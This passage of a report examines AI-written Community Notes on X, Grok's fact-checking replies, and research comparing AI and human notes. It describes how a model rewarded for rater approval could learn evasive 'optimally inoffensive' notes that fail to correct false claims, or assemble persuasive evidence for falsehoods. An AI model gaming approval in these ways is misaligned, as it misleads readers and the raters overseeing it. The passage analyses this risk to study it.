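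There are no results yet from Latin America, where Meta is not publishing notes during the tests. Facebook and Instagram users outside the United States cannot see American notes either. Mündges complains that Meta has not said what publication rate, speed or coverage would count as success, or what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers in Latin America.

### Whether notes have corrected an official body

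Notes have corrected governments, at least on political claims. In November 2022 the White House tweeted that older Americans were getting their biggest increase in Social Security payments in ten years "through President Biden's leadership". A note explained that the payments rise automatically with inflation under a 1972 law, and the White House deleted the tweet. The correction was quick and embarrassing, and no government or fact-checking employee had to approve it.

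But the note relied on how an official programme works, and the mistake was a boast that any reader could check. There appears to be no well-documented case of a displayed note exposing a health agency's scientific error before specialists did, or overturning a professional fact-checker's verdict. Getting such a note displayed would be hard, because its writer would need a source that raters trust more than the agency, and on a divided subject one camp could keep it hidden.

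X's public data includes hidden notes and the time each was written, so researchers could search it properly. They could list posts by health agencies and fact-checkers that later proved wrong, then look for early notes that identified the mistake. If they found accurate notes that X never displayed, the weakness would lie in the rating system. If they found no accurate notes, the crowd probably knew no more than the institution did.

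## Combining AI writers with human raters

Most false posts on X never get a note, partly because volunteers have to research and write each one. An AI program can draft a note within minutes and let human raters decide whether it is published.

### Who writes and who decides

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) argues that people trust notes because of who rates them, not who writes them. It concludes that AI and human writers should submit notes to a single pool, where the same raters judge them by the same rules. Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X.

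The ratings would also train the AI, through a method Li and colleagues call reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The system uses those predictions to estimate the draft's note intercept, the score that determines whether X displays a note, and rewards the writing model for raising it.

### How an AI program earns the right to write

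X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, describe the admission process. A new AI writer first writes practice notes that nobody rates, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A model, ClaimOpinion, must also predict that raters would find enough of them relevant and free of opinion.

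The program can then submit notes to raters, up to a daily limit that depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated Helpful − notes rated Not Helpful) / all notes counted

An AI program with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can submit 500. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4% end up Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a hit rate of 1.4%, which would allow an AI program about five notes a day.

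X also controls which posts the program receives. The shortest of its four lists has about 430 posts a day, all with several requests for a note. The longest has about 24,000 and includes posts with a single sign of doubt, such as a reply asking "@grok is this true?" Only programs with a good record can use the longer lists. The typical post is about ten hours old when it reaches the shortest list and three hours old when it reaches the longest, so a good record also lets a program respond sooner.

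### Inside the Community Writer

SpaceXAI built the busiest AI writer itself. Its Community Writer works in four steps:

1. A model predicts which posts could get a Helpful note and drops most of the others.
2. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post and draft notes. One is a standard model, and SpaceXAI trained the other on Community Notes data. Either can decline to write.
3. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each. Other models then reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, that repeat recent mistakes, or whose sources do not match the post's images.
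4. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

Over four weeks in June 2026, the longest list supplied 682,889 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes on 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. Raters approved notes on 946.

The AI therefore decides which of its drafts people can rate. An accurate note likely to divide raters may never reach them, or may disappear after a few ratings. SpaceXAI could measure this loss by keeping a random sample of the notes it would normally delete and counting how many eventually become Helpful.

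### AI notes and human notes compared

Whether AI notes do better than human ones depends on which posts researchers compare. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers seven months of public data, including 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. De and colleagues studied notes that people help to revise, using AI and human notes as a baseline.

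| Study | Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | Notes from February to early May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Notes on the same set of posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first two comparisons favour AI, but AI programs choose from posts that people have already questioned, while human writers can choose any post. The AI programs' higher success rate may come partly from writing about easier or more prominent posts.

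Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite problem. Their program could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, and X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. The researchers therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes averaged 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons, a small advantage.

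That advantage also varied with raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The choice of sources may be one reason. Reuters was cited in 7.7% of AI notes and Snopes in 3.9%, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% of human notes. Human writers linked far more often to other posts on X.

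The AI writer did best on health and conspiracy theories, where reliable sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on AI-generated images and videos. Its most distinctive fault was writing unnecessary notes, often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Among ratings that were at least partly critical, raters marked the note as unnecessary in 37% of those for AI notes and 26% of those for human notes.

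AI saves time mostly in writing notes, not in rating them. By June 2026, the Community Writer's note came first on 60% of the posts where someone else also had one. Raters decide on AI notes only slightly faster. R Street Institute found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict, compared with 6.3 for human notes. AI writers have also increased coverage. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes grew by 86% in the year after AI writers were introduced, and that 42% of posts with a Helpful note had no human proposal.

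All these figures measure raters' approval, not accuracy. The nearest thing to an accuracy check in Li and Bakker's study is the "Incorrect" tag, which critical raters gave to AI and human notes about equally often (24% and 23%).

### Notes that people help to revise

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then rewrites using contributors' ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions written on 10,600 posts by early May. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among those linked to the largest gains.

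But only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful. Counting each post once instead of each version could raise that to about 3% at most. The main problem seems to be a shortage of raters. A typical collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human note. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second, so each rewrite had to gain approval almost from scratch. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward. The posts may also have been harder to correct, since three-quarters had no other note.

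Contributors had limited control over the text because Grok chose which suggestions to use. It adopted 38% of criticisms of its sources but only 1% of suggestions based on personal values, which is sensible for a factual note. About 5% of all suggestions objected to the use of AI.

### What a model learns from approval

A model trained on ratings may learn to write notes that offend nobody. Suppose a post claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and the overall mean rating is 0.4, as in the earlier two-camp example.

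| Draft | First camp's rating | Second camp's rating | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism." | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| "Researchers are still studying autism's causes. Parents can ask a doctor about vaccines." | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The second draft earns the higher reward, although it does not correct the post. Li and colleagues warn that AI notes could converge on an "optimally inoffensive" style, and propose rewarding some variety as well as high scores. They also warn that a capable model could assemble convincing evidence for a false claim. They suggest having one AI attack a note's evidence while another defends it, so that raters can see the weak points. That might help raters catch errors they could recognise, but not errors that they and both models share. To find those, X would need specialists to check a random sample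 of displayed notes.

AI writers could also overwhelm the raters, although at present they use raters' time more efficiently than people do. R Street Institute calculated that AI notes needed 304 ratings for each one that appeared, compared with 908 for human notes. In June the Community Writer produced 52% of Helpful notes and used 22% of ratings. Even so, 54% of notes without a verdict that month had fewer than ten ratings, and almost no note appears with so few.

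The supply of raters may also shrink. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who compared participation in Community Notes with its trend before X added Grok in March 2025. Over the next three months, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that trend. Something else may have changed then too, so this does not prove that Grok drove volunteers away. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that researchers know little about why people volunteer, which makes it hard to predict how many will stay if AI does most of the writing.

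The writing of Community Notes is already highly concentrated in a few AI accounts. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, identified a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle that had published 1,143 notes in eleven weeks. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, which found that the accounts' languages and topics reflected how their operators had set them up. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, replied that people clearly value AI notes.

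If a few similar models write most of the notes, they may misread the same source or overlook the same subjects. Raters can reject bad notes, but rating doesn't fill gaps in coverage. Raters also judge less independently if they check notes by asking an AI. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human-written notes linked to Grok.

Such errors can spread. Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote the false note that dated a Boston protest video to 2017, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* reports that Grok then told users the video was old and cited a proposed note that raters had not approved. Anyone who consulted both would have seen two AI systems agree, although one was relying on the other. Grok gave the correct date two days later.

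A separate concern is that SpaceXAI now writes about half of the corrections that appear on its own platform. Outsiders can use X's public data to test whether the Community Writer corrects false posts by Elon Musk as often as similar posts by other people.

### Asking Grok about a post

Many users tag Grok in a reply instead of waiting for a note, and it answers publicly within the conversation. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

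Grok is much faster than Community Notes and covers more posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Grok typically replied in 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts had a displayed Community Note by October, and the typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. But far fewer people see Grok's answers than see notes. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that Grok's replies rarely reach anyone beyond the person who asked.

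Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes cannot do. When it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes supporting posts in the sample, but X's rules prevented any of these notes from appearing. Community Notes therefore doesn't help people who doubt accurate posts.

Grok's verdicts match those of professional fact-checkers a little more than half the time. In an early sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers on 54.5%, while they agreed with each other on 64.0%. Wack and Warren report that the gap almost disappeared in a later version of the study with 188 posts, where Grok 3 agreed with the fact-checkers on 57.9% and they agreed with each other on 59.3%. The posts were hard enough that even the professionals often disagreed.

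Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had labeled misleading (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). Either the AI or the note may have been wrong in these cases. The two AIs also directly contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts they both rated.

Users often cannot check Grok's reasons. Wack and Warren found that Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30% of its answers and referred vaguely to reports or searches in 60%. SpaceXAI could reduce this problem by requiring a link in every verdict.

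Breaking news is especially difficult to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's problems during the June 2025 conflict. Professional fact-checks can help once they are published. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers the 2026 war in Iran, found that Grok gave accurate answers in some conversations and cited the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh.

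People's politics affect which AI they ask and how they react to it. Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Renault and his colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that an answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. An AI fact-checker may therefore lose the cross-party trust that Community Notes tries to build, even if its answers are accurate.

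### What could carry over to private chats

Developers of AI assistants could borrow parts of Community Notes, even though a private conversation has no public post to annotate and no raters watching. Most of the ideas below are proposals.

**Training on bridging scores.** A developer could recruit people with different views, train a model to predict their ratings, and reward answers that both sides find helpful. To avoid rewarding evasion, the developer should first discard answers that are inaccurate or don't address the question, then use the bridging score to choose among the rest. SpaceXAI's version of Grok that learned from Community Notes data comes closest to a trial of this method, but it writes public notes and does not answer private questions. The method would help more with wording an answer about abortion law than with giving the dose of a medicine. Rival developers might have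 to collect their own ratings, because X forbids using its content to train foundation models, the large general models behind assistants.

**Public panels.** A panel could rate a sample of an assistant's answers each month, such as 1,000 answers with ten ratings each. The questions could come from volunteers or test scripts, so nobody would have to read private chats. The panel could not stop a bad answer from reaching a user, but it could show that an assistant often treats one side unfairly. In Glauser's article, misinformation researcher Cameron Martel similarly proposes that social media users rate AI fact-checks. He and his colleagues found that people can trust a jury of laypeople as much as experts if it is large, its members consult each other, and it represents both parties equally. Trust does not guarantee accuracy, so specialists should check the factual claims separately.

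**Using published corrections** is the idea with the most direct evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models, tested on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated, did better when given evidence that researchers had selected. Publishing a correction on the open web is less dependable. After the British fact-checker Full Fact published an article debunking fake images of Earth, it asked chatbots about the images again. Grok and one Gemini model used the article and answered correctly, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. A developer could require the assistant to search a database of corrections before answering.

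**Notes as a labelled source.** If a user asks about a claim that has a Helpful note, the assistant could show the note with its date, its source and a short explanation of how raters approved it. Li and colleagues propose a broader layer of notes that a browser could display on any web page. They argue that shared notes will matter more if personal assistants increasingly adapt information to each user's existing beliefs. A developer could test notes in an assistant by showing them to a random half of users who ask about such claims, then comparing how accurately the two groups answer questions about the claims a week later.
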